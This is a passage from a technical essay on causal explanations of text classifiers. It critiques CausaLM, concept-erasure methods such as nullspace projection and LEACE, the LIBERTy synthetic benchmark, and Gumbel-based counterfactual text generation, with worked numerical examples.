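### Results for adjectives, gender and race

The experiments on adjectives used product and film reviews. To get a reference effect, Feder and colleagues deleted every adjective from a review and recorded how the original classifier's output changed. In the experiments on gender and race, a classifier sorted 33,738 sentences generated from 42 templates by mood. To get the reference effect for these, they swapped names and pronouns, for example replacing Sara with Dan.

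Each experiment had a balanced, a "gentle" and an "aggressive" version. For adjectives, the gentle version left out the half of the negative reviews with the most adjectives, and the aggressive version also left out the half of the positive reviews with the fewest. The correlation between adjectives and a positive label rose from 0.06 in the balanced version to 0.40 in the gentle one and 0.76 in the aggressive one. For gender and race, the correlation with the label rose from almost zero to about 0.07 and then 0.24.

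| Feature | Bias | Reference | *CausaLM* | Observed difference | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| | gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| | aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| | gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| | aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
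| Race | balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 (misprint?) | 0.591 |
| | gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| | aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

The *CausaLM* estimate is always within 0.04 of the reference, which is accurate enough for large effects. The method clearly detects that the classifier trained on the most biased data depends heavily on race. Its accuracy is poor for small effects. With balanced data, the estimate for gender is 45% too high and the estimate for race is more than three times the reference. The method also ranks the two smallest race effects in the wrong order.

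Nullspace projection, an erasure method with no control features, overestimates every effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that it also removes information about the control features. In balanced data, the estimated effect of race is 0.591, while the reference effects of race and gender add up to only 0.10, so I doubt that this is the whole explanation there. The projection probably damaged information about mood as well, and they also used a different kind of final classifier with it. On CEBaB, where it is called INLP, the method was among the best by cosine distance.

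### Absolute and signed averages

*CausaLM* compares its estimates and the observed difference with a reference that takes the absolute value of the effect for each text before averaging. The observed difference takes the absolute value only after averaging, so opposite effects can cancel out. This may explain part of *CausaLM*'s large apparent advantage over the observed difference, especially for adjectives in balanced data, where the reference is 0.397 and the observed difference is 0.01. Feder and colleagues treat this gap as a failure of correlation to measure causation.

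Suppose there are just two reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable. Deleting the adjectives lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.6 for the favourable review and raises it from 0.1 to 0.4 for the unfavourable one.

- Absolute values first: each review changes by 0.3 in each of the two classes, or 0.6 in total, so the average is 0.6.
- Averages first: the average probability of "positive" is 0.5 with the adjectives and 0.5 without them, so the difference is 0.

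This example has no confounding, because the same two reviews appear with and without their adjectives, so the whole gap between 0.6 and 0 comes from cancellation. The effects of real adjectives probably cancel similarly, since adjectives strengthen both praise and criticism.

The balanced gender data provide stronger evidence. Feder and colleagues chose the names in these sentences at random, so nothing should confound gender, and the observed difference should equal the signed average effect, apart from chance. The observed difference is 0.02, with an upper confidence limit of 0.05, while the reference is 0.086. Most of that gap must therefore come from positive and negative effects cancelling out. A fair test of the baseline would compare it with the signed average of the reference changes, which the paper does not report.

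The average of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute value of the average change, so an observed difference larger than the reference must come from confounding or chance. This happens for race in the gentle version. It also appears to happen in the balanced version, but the published confidence interval for the observed difference of 0.08 runs from 0.02 down to 0.014, which doesn't include 0.08. A difference of 0.008 with an interval from 0.002 to 0.014 would make sense.

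None of this affects the comparison between *CausaLM* and the reference, because both take the absolute value for each text before averaging. However, the paper defines the effect as the absolute value of the average, so its estimator doesn't measure the effect it defines.

### Erasing a feature from a finished model

*CausaLM* needs a new encoder for every feature. Linear erasure instead edits the vectors of a finished model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training a linear probe for the feature, which multiplies each vector x by a list of weights w. The projection

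P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

then removes the part of x that lies along w. (I is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged.) The probe now gives every text a score of zero. A new probe may still find the feature in another direction, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to a set of word vectors to remove gender. A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A classifier with nonlinear layers after the point of erasure may therefore still be able to use the feature.

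Amnesic probing uses this projection to delete a property and test whether the model relies on it. Elazar and colleagues chose projection over adversarial training because adversarial training would have changed the model they wanted to study. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal of that size would do. As another, they gave the model the correct value of the erased property and trained the final layer further to see whether that property alone could repair the damage.

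To remove parts of speech, grouped into twelve coarse categories, the projection removed 264 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Supplying the parts of speech fully restored accuracy, which is good evidence that BERT used parts of speech. For grammatical dependencies, the projection removed 738 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions also reduced it to 12.3%, so the result is little evidence about whether BERT used dependencies.

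*LEACE* (2023) describes a way to erase a feature in one step. The method relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than guess a feature if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of that feature. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a group of texts is its score for the group's average vector. If the groups of texts with different values of the feature all have the same average vector, they get the same average score, and under the usual kinds of loss the classifier does no better than one that ignores the text.

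The smallest edit that equalises the averages is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors. The formula works from right to left. It centres the vector, and W rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the directions that vary with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the information that linear classifiers could use. For a feature with two values, this takes out at most one direction.

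*LEACE* repeated amnesic probing for 18 part-of-speech tags, using both nullspace projection, which removed 360 dimensions, and LEACE, which removed 17. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) likewise found that one well-chosen projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed the rest of the vector space less.

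Two methods that both remove all the linear information about a feature can still give different estimates of its effect. The LEACE paper reports erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The model's error at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older linear method, while erasing random directions made no difference. An analyst using only the older method would have estimated an effect more than twice as large as with LEACE.

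### What else disappears with the feature

Removing fewer dimensions can still remove more than the target. For the first news classifier, 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.1T, suppose that each article's vector contains only T (the politician's name) and A (harsh adjectives), and that half of the articles name him.

To erase the politician, LEACE sets T to 0.5 in every article. Since 80% of the articles that name him are harsh, compared with 20% of the others, A would still help reveal whether an article names him. LEACE therefore also subtracts 0.3 from A in the articles that name him and adds 0.3 in the others. The average prediction is then 0.45 in both groups.

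The erasure has therefore removed the whole observed difference of 0.46. The same happens with any linear classifier, because groups with equal average vectors get equal average outputs. This difference is the correct total effect if the politician causes the harsher wording, but it is far too high if the outlet's leaning causes both. LEACE makes the same edit in either case because it does not use the causal graph.

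Nullspace projection has a further problem, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, illustrate with a profession classifier that ignores gender. In a version with invented numbers, the vector for each person has two entries, −1 or 1 for profession and −2 or 2 for gender. The classifier looks only at the sign of the first entry. Suppose that the probe for gender has learned weights of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender, because the two correlate in its training data. After the projection, the first entry becomes

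0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender

For two people with a profession entry of 1, this gives 1.60 for the person whose gender entry is −2 and −0.32 for the person whose gender entry is 2. They now get different predictions, so the attempt to erase gender has made the classifier depend on it. A researcher using amnesic probing would see the drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the original classifier had used gender.

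Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for gender may also use profession, even if gender has its own entry that predicts it perfectly. A probe trained to leave the widest possible margin between the groups will do this if profession separates the borderline cases. In their experiments, projection removed more of the useful information as the correlation between the feature and the task grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

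The control features in *CausaLM* are meant to prevent this kind of damage. In the news example, the encoder would have to keep information about the adjectives while removing information about the politician. But an article's harshness is enough to predict with 80% accuracy whether it names him. The encoder can't preserve the adjectives perfectly and also reduce the adversary to chance accuracy, so training has to compromise between the two goals.

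Feder and colleagues tested what information their encoders had kept. Probes for gender and adjectives did only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control features fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. They acknowledge that the encoders may also have lost information about other confounders. In the biased gender data, mood correlated with gender but race was the control feature, so the experiments did not protect mood, the feature that most needed protection.

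Other methods try to preserve the information the task needs. Ravfogel and colleagues train each probe on texts from a single class, such as biographies of nurses, because gender can remain detectable among nurses even if it is undetectable in the full data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes between erasing a feature globally and erasing it within each class. It discusses SPLINCE, a linear method that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. In the news example, SPLINCE would preserve harshness only to the extent that harshness predicts the label.

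### Comparing two classifiers

*CausaLM* compares two classifiers, although the question was how one classifier uses a feature. The second classifier's encoder has had extra training, and each classifier has learned its task separately. Separately trained networks rarely give identical probabilities, and these accidental differences don't cancel out because the method takes the absolute difference in probability for each text.

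Feder and colleagues define a check for this problem, in which the second encoder gets extra training but does not have to forget anything. If the check gave a difference of 0.03 for race, the estimate of 0.046 in balanced data would mean very little. Their tables of effects do not include the check's results. They do report that the findings were very similar when both encoders had extra training, so the extra training probably does not explain the estimated effects, but accidental differences between separately trained classifiers still could.

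Their experiment on topics suggests that the problem may be substantial. They made an encoder forget a topic typical of film reviews, using balanced data in which the topic hardly correlated with the label. The estimated effect was 0.207 for film reviews and 0.147 for reviews of kitchen appliances, where the topic has an average share of only 0.002. Some of the effect on kitchen reviews may be real, because the encoder also forgets that a review lacks the topic. But I would expect a much smaller effect if the method isolated the topic well.

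Amnesic probing removes a feature from the model's internal representation and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The model then processes vectors unlike any in training, and may perform badly for that reason alone. Removing random directions instead is only a partial check, because they may affect the model's predictions less than the directions that carry a feature.

The estimated influence of a feature can depend heavily on whether the classifier is retrained after the feature is erased. The *LEACE* experiments also erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the original classifier, but only to 0.158 after the classifier was retrained on the erased vectors. The estimated influence of gender on the gap is therefore about a third as large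 with retraining, apparently because the retrained classifier restored much of the gap by using information that correlates with gender.

### Absence and other values

Erasure shows what happens when a feature is absent, while the causal concept effect compares two of its values. This difference causes no difficulty for adjectives, because a review can have none. But changing the gender in a sentence about a woman makes it a sentence about a man, and English pronouns make it hard to write a version with no gender. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that their estimates for gender and race agree closely with the reference effects.

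That agreement may be partly accidental. In the linear news classifier, changing T from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by 0.10, but replacing it with the neutral value of 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. If the mood classifier behaves similarly, perfect erasure should give about half the effect of swapping names. For gender in balanced data that would be 0.043, but the estimate was 0.125. Side effects of retraining or damage to other features could explain the difference.

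Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, propose a way to set a feature to another value. They split each vector into a part that linear classifiers could use to predict the feature and a part that they could not. They keep the latter, x⊥, and replace the former with

W(z)x⊥ + b(z)

This is a regression, fitted only to texts with the desired value z, that predicts the missing part from the part that remains. An analyst can therefore study each value separately, for example each ethnic group. Lemberger and Saillenfest also show that the result is the average of Pearl's counterfactuals under a structural model in which the vectors follow a normal distribution and x⊥ does not depend on the feature.

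Their graph has no common cause of the target feature and the rest of the text, so features correlated with the target still change along with it. In the news example, a harsh article about the politician has T = 1 and A = 1. Setting T to 0 by their method also lowers A to 0.4, and the prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.34, again a change of 0.46 instead of 0.10.

An article whose adjectives are either harsh or mild cannot have a harshness of 0.4, so no text corresponds to this vector. LEACE can produce even stranger vectors, such as one that gives a mild article about the politician a harshness of −0.3 and a "probability" of −0.03. A classifier's response to such vectors may be weak evidence of how it treats text that people write. Lemberger and Saillenfest consider it an advantage that their method still works when no sensible counterfactual text exists.

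*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) turns edited vectors back into text so that people can see what an edit changed. A reader could notice, for instance, that an edit to gender also changed someone's job. But if the reconstruction produces a plausible sentence from an implausible vector, the classifier may respond differently to the sentence than to the vector.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares methods that remove a property from a model's vectors with methods that set it to another value. It scores each intervention on how completely it changes the target property and how well it leaves other properties alone. Every method tested had to trade one off against the other. Setting another value was generally more complete and more reliable than removal, even when the two methods were otherwise nearly identical.

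## Tests on texts generated from a known causal model

Testing a method that erases features, rewrites texts or matches texts requires knowing a feature's true effect on the classifier's output, which nobody knows for real texts. CEBaB's human edits only approximate this effect, because the editors had to guess what the diner would have written. If a method disagrees with the edits, either could be wrong.

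Researchers can write down a causal model first and then generate texts from it. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, adapted existing text generators to do this and used the generated texts to compare four methods of estimating causal effects from text. Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy to test explanations of classifiers. Its reference answers are structural counterfactuals derived from a fully specified causal model with the noise held fixed.

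### From equations to a personal statement

LIBERTy has three datasets:

- CV screening: personal statements by job applicants, which a classifier sorts into three levels of quality
- Disease detection: posts on a medical forum, which a classifier sorts into migraine, sinusitis and influenza
- Workplace violence: interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts no violence, verbal violence or physical violence

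Toker and colleagues wrote the graphs and equations by hand, guided by medical studies and labour statistics. Each graph has at least eight variables, counting the label, and some features influence others.

Each text starts with feature values drawn from the equations, and a persona and a template drawn at random. The persona is a few facts about an invented person, such as why she became a biotech analyst. The template is the outline of a text. For the CV data, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro derived 1,235 templates from 342 real personal statements. GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words from the feature values, the persona and the template, without seeing the causal graph.

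A language model normally chooses each word at random, according to the probabilities it computes. This randomness would add an unrecorded noise term, so the original text and its counterfactual could differ purely by chance. Toker and colleagues therefore set GPT-4o to always choose the most probable word. Used alone, this setting produces generic texts, and only one for each combination of features. The personas and templates restore variety in a form that researchers can record and reuse.

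### One applicant's counterfactual

The equations treat features as numbers. In the CV data, gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, age group runs from 0 to 2, and race is 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian. Education is

0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise

rounded to a whole number between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). Gender has no other arrow to a feature or to the label, so everything else it changes, it changes through education.

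This example uses a White woman in the middle age group, with invented noise values. Pearl's first step, inferring the noise, is unnecessary because the noise values are already recorded. The second step sets gender to 1, and the third recomputes every variable that depends on gender.

| Variable | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (2 + 1 + 0) + 0.2 = 1.4: bachelor's | 0.4 × (2 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 = 1.8: master's |
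| Work experience | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.3: 6–10 years | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.6: 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.9: medium | 0.45 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.35: medium |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2: no | 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4: no |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (1 + 1) + 0.1 = 0.4: no | 0.15 × (2 + 2) + 0.1 = 0.7: yes |
| Quality (true label) | 0.3 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) + 0.1 = 0.7: potential hire | 0.3 × (2 + 0 + 1 + 2) + 0.1 = 1.6: recommended |

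GPT-4o then writes a second statement from the new feature values and the same persona and template. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the two statements is the total effect of gender for this applicant.

For most applicants, changing the gender changes nothing else. Gender adds 0.4 to the education level before rounding, so the level changes for only about 40% of applicants.

Even with all the noise fixed, the two texts can differ in unintended ways. In one published pair, the only feature that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also adds mentions of leading teams and increasing client engagement. Under the definition, these additions count as effects of the intervention because GPT-4o is one of the model's equations. But someone who wants to know how a classifier treats socioeconomic status would consider them accidental.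 LIBERTy's reference effects therefore reflect some accidental rewording, as human edits do.

The generated texts leave out some feature values, and a classifier cannot respond to a change that its text does not express. Thirteen people checked samples and found that the texts stated or implied 94.2% of the feature values overall, but only 84.7% in the CV data. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive features. The same people rated how plausible it was that one person had written both texts of a counterfactual pair in parallel worlds. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5.

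### How the explanation methods scored

Toker and colleagues tested five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts, and gave only instructions to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o. They applied eight explanation methods: rewriting by Gemini, five kinds of matching, LEACE and ConceptSHAP.

One score is the error distance, the average of the three distances used with CEBaB. The other measures order-faithfulness as the share of comparisons in which the method ranks two changes correctly. Each comparison takes one text, one class and two possible changes to the text, such as more education and a different gender, and tests which change raises the probability of that class more. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

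| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Violence | Disease | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Matching, similar predicted feature probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Matching, same predicted features | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
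| Matching, pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.46 | – |

The first two columns of scores are averages over the datasets, and the last three give order-faithfulness for each dataset. The LEACE figures cover only the disease data, where a symptom can be absent, and only the three fine-tuned classifiers. On the same data and classifiers, rewriting scored 0.47 and the best of the matching methods scored 0.79. So neither LEACE nor rewriting ranked symptoms better than chance in this comparison.

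The best matching method compares texts using a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the label. This gives it an advantage with the classifier that is also a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for that task, where its order-faithfulness was 0.88. Without that classifier, its average falls from 0.74 to 0.71, still ahead of the next-best method at 0.67.

A score of only 0.10, with Llama 3.1 on the disease posts, also distorts the average for rewriting. Either rewriting got the order backwards almost every time or, more probably, many of its estimated effects were exactly tied, and a tie counts as wrong unless the true effects are tied too. Without Llama, rewriting averages 0.54, which is slightly better than chance but still below the best matching method's 0.78.

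Explanations that score individual words did worse than random baselines in a third of the configurations that *ICE* (2026) tested across seven language models.

Rewriting does better when used to rank whole features by their average effect over a dataset. Its order-faithfulness on this task was 0.77 for violence, 0.48 for disease and 0.60 for CVs, compared with 0.86, 0.88 and 0.78 for the best matching method. For GPT-4o on the violence data, both scored 0.95. Some errors in individual rewrites apparently cancel out when the effects are averaged. ConceptSHAP, which Toker and colleagues tested only on this task, scored between 0.33 and 0.45.

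### Why rewriting lost its lead

On CEBaB, rewriting came much closer to the reference effects than matching did. Toker and colleagues argue that a language model can do well on CEBaB merely by imitating human editors, because both tend to change a text as little as possible. On LIBERTy, they say, the same edits fail because they reflect the language model's assumptions rather than the mechanism that generated the data.

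Rewriting did worst on the disease posts, at 0.36, and best on the nurse interviews, at 0.58. This suggests that ignorance of the mechanism isn't the main problem, because that should hurt rewriting most where one change has many consequences. In the disease graph, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, headache. For the other five symptoms, the correct counterfactual changes only that symptom, which is the kind of edit language models are supposed to be good at. In the nurse interviews, race and gender each affect a nurse's licence, department and seniority. The order of the three datasets stays the same without Llama.

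How easily an editor can find the feature in the text may matter more. In the interviews, most features appear in the answer to a single question. In the posts, GPT-4o mentions the symptoms while describing the patient's job and hobbies. One patient's slight weakness, for example, also makes it hard for her to be "fully present and engaged" with the people she cares for. A rewrite that removes the word "fatigued" may leave details like this in the text.

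Matching may also benefit from how LIBERTy produces its texts. GPT-4o wrote both the reference counterfactuals and the texts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the rewrites. A classifier fine-tuned on GPT-4o's stock phrases may respond differently when Gemini describes the same symptom in other words. Toker and colleagues mention the shared source as a reason why matching works and count it in the method's favour. That is partly fair, because a company that matches real applicants' statements would also draw them from the same population as the statements it wants to explain. But statements written by many people vary more than the output of one language model that always chooses the most probable word.

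The prompted classifiers provide a partial test because they were not trained on these texts. For GPT-4o on the CV data, rewriting had the lowest error distance of all the methods, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the best matching method. We would expect this if familiarity with GPT-4o's phrasing explained the results for the fine-tuned classifiers. But on the disease posts, rewriting was far worse than matching for GPT-4o too (0.79 compared with 0.46). The two explanations would be easier to separate if GPT-4o wrote the rewrites or a different model wrote the texts for matching.

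Two smaller choices also favoured matching. Each matching estimate averages three texts, which reduces chance errors, whereas rewriting seems to use only one. The rewriting prompt was also not the best of the four that Toker and colleagues compared on the CV data, although they describe it as the best. Its order-faithfulness was 0.54, compared with 0.58 for a prompt that lists all the features and says some may need adjusting. A gain of 0.04 would not close the gap between rewriting and matching.

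Text length could also matter, because CEBaB's reviews are short and LIBERTy's texts run to 300 words or more. *ICE* reports that scores for the same explanations differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the test altered the text. Deleting words usually gave higher scores than the alternative method on short texts and lower scores on long texts.

### How strongly the classifiers responded

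The same pairs of texts show how sensitive each classifier is to each feature. The sensitivity score, which ignores the direction of each change, runs from 0 to 2. For the CV and violence data, Toker and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature affects the true label.

| Data | Feature | Qwen 2.5 (fine-tuned) | Llama 3.1 (prompted) | GPT-4o (prompted) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
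| Violence | Race | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| | Gender | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| | Age | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| | Department | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 | 1.232 |
| CV | Race | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| | Gender | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| | Age | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| | Education | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| | Work experience | 0.756 | 0.381 | 0.727 | 0.866 |

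Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen reflected the data's causal structure best among the fine-tuned classifiers, which is true for the violence data but not for the CV data. On the violence data, Qwen's scores differed from the true effects by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. On the CV data, the average difference was 0.22 for Qwen and 0.18 for DeBERTa, and Qwen classified only 49% of the statements correctly.

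The prompted models mostly responded less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned ones did. Toker and colleagues believe this reflects training intended to reduce bias. That explanation is doubtful for Llama on the violence data. Its scores for all seven features lie between 0.208 and 0.227, so it was almost as sensitive to a nurse's race as to her department. Accidental rewording by GPT-4o could produce scores like these even if Llama ignored every feature.

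GPT-4o's response to race in the violence data is an exception because it exceeds the true effect. The prompt may have contributed, since it lists race among the factors "known to be linked to" violence at work. But it also lists gender and age, and GPT-4o responded less to those.

Much of GPT-4o's apparent response to race may instead be a response to nurses working in emergency or psychiatric departments. The scores measure total effects, and in this causal graph race affects the nurse's department, the feature to which GPT-4o responded most. According to the equations, an average change of race moves the department by about two thirds of a step, a change of gender moves it by half a step, and a change of age does not move it. GPT-4o's scores for race, gender and age are in the same order. Its response to race in the CV data may likewise come from education. Measuring the direct effects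 would require pairs of texts in which the department or the education stays the same.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models may respond quite differently.

### What an invented causal model can test

These equations are not a realistic description of the labour market. In them, race is a scale on which each step, from Black to Hispanic to White to Asian, adds the same amount of education. Toker and colleagues argue that this does not matter for testing explanations, because an explanation is faithful if it describes what the classifier does, whether the classifier has learned real causes, invented ones or accidental correlations. The test only requires a causal model that allows precise interventions. They add that language models write a growing share of the texts that real classifiers receive.

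The reply holds for the reference effects. If GPT-4o's rating changes when an applicant's education changes, the new text caused the change, however that text was produced. But a benchmark is meant to help people choose a method for other texts, and the reply does not show that the methods would rank the same way on them. Rewriting did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy, so the ranking depends on the data.

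A language model can make the equations less arbitrary. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024), a user draws the graph and a language model supplies the values of the variables, so nobody has to invent a coefficient for the effect of age on education. The method is used to test ways of estimating treatment effects. One drawback is that the language model may become a hidden common cause of all the variables it supplies.

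### Holding a language model's sampling noise fixed

Toker and colleagues removed the randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words. They point out that one can also keep the randomness and reuse it for the counterfactual text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, using the Gumbel-max trick. For every word that could come next, this procedure adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the word's probability, then selects the word with the highest total. Each word is still selected with its original probability, but all the randomness is in a list of numbers that can be saved.

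Suppose a review begins "The waiter was", and a change to the prompt then makes the service good. The totals below use invented probabilities and noise.

| Next word | Noise | Original probability | Original total | New probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.31 | 0.1 | −2.10 |
| slow | 1.5 | 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.2 | −0.11 |
| friendly | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.90 | 0.7 | **0.04** |

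The word "slow" in the original review becomes "friendly" in the counterfactual. If a weaker change to the prompt had given probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the same noise would have produced "slow" again.

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the second sentence stayed the same, and the wording began to change in the third. Maeve then wished for her lost love to return, while Lyra had ended up alone. Across 4,000 shorter outputs with one word changed, reusing the noise also kept the rest of the text closer to the original. As with LIBERTy's statements, a small change can still have large and apparently irrelevant consequences when the noise is fixed.

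They also used the method to measure the effect of sex on income in census records that Llama 3 had made up. For the direct effect, they changed a person's sex, kept the other attributes listed before income, and regenerated the income. For the total effect, they changed the person's sex and regenerated everything listed after it. Men's incomes mostly stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and women's mostly stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men, although the median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect.

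The causal order in this experiment is the order of the words. Because the records list race after sex, changing someone's sex could change their race. Education comes after income, so it could not mediate any of the effect of sex on income.

Noise can be saved only while a language model is writing a text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer noise for an existing text. At each position in the text, they draw a total (score plus noise) for the word that appears and lower totals for all the other words. Subtracting the model's scores from these totals leaves noise values that would have made the model write this text. Many sets of values would have done so, and the method draws one at random.

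Researchers generated counterfactual versions of texts to see what changes when someone alters the model that wrote them. One alteration was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Of the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences about the museum, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Unrelated details also changed; for example, a founder called Bernard le Gendre became Pope Hadrian. Researchers could use the same procedure to find out which other features of a text change when they erase one feature from a model's vectors.

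The counterfactual depends on an assumption about how the model samples, which cannot be checked from its probabilities. Another common way to sample is to lay the words end to end on a line, each as long as its probability, and pick a random point. In the waiter example, suppose the order is "friendly", "rude", "slow". Originally, "slow" covers the points from 0.7 to 1. After the service improves, "rude" covers the points from 0.7 to 0.8, so a point at 0.75 would change "slow" to "rude", even though "rude" has become much less likely. The result also depends on the order of the words.

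The Gumbel-max trick rules out such switches. It has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a word can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice if sampling works by adding independent noise from one distribution to each word's score and taking the maximum. But other mechanisms are also stable and can give different counterfactuals, so stability alone does not determine which mechanism to use.

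*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that counterfactuals of this kind always make the originally observed word more likely. This helps when the word is unrelated to the changed feature, but it also favours the old wording where the change requires new wording. The noise is also tied to positions in the text. If the counterfactual gains one word early on, the noise still favours the original's twelfth word in twelfth place, where it may no longer fit.

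In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply inferred noise to texts written by people. They aim to show students a version of their own work that would get a different score, such as a better one, on one criterion. They multiply the noise by an adjustable factor, and a larger factor keeps the new text closer to the student's. On summaries by school students, agreement between the intended score and an automatic grader's score was 0.67 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.33 for the best of three other methods. One of those methods stayed closer to the original texts (a similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.39), but its agreement was 0.10.

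With any factor other than 1, the result is no longer a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because the noise has changed. Even with a factor of 1, the inferred noise describes how a language model could have written the summary, but the student chose the words by a different process, for which nobody has written an equation.

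## Whether one feature of a text can be changed alone

The method in *CausaLM* depends on being able to set one feature of a human-written text without changing any others, which Feder and colleagues call an important assumption.

Structural causal models generally allow a change in one feature to cause changes in others. But the features must still be distinct, so that someone could set one without thereby setting another. This can be a problem for texts, because some of their features consist partly of the same words.

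The topic of a review can be hard to change without also changing its sentiment. Feder and colleagues used software to find 50 topics in product and film reviews, each a set of words that tend to occur together. One topic's ten most typical words include "movie", "film", "acting" and "bad". Removing this topic from a review would also remove some of the criticism, because "bad" belongs to both. A causal arrow from topic to sentiment would misdescribe this overlap, since an arrow connects two things that could vary separately. Feder and colleagues did not edit reviews to remove topics, because no automatic procedure could do this and leave the sentences grammatical.

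Replacing "Ethel" with "Madison" in a CV changes only one word, but it also suggests a much younger applicant. The swap is still exact if an auditor wants to know how the classifier treats the name, because any reaction to the implied age is part of that effect. If the auditor wants to measure the effect of ethnicity or gender, however, the implied age and social class distort the result. The auditor can then average over many names, chosen so that age and class balance out. The auditor could also state the applicant's ethnicity and age outright, but this tests the response to a stated ethnicity, whereas most CVs only hint at it.

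### Edits that change other features too

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit combines the intended change with incidental changes of wording. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%.

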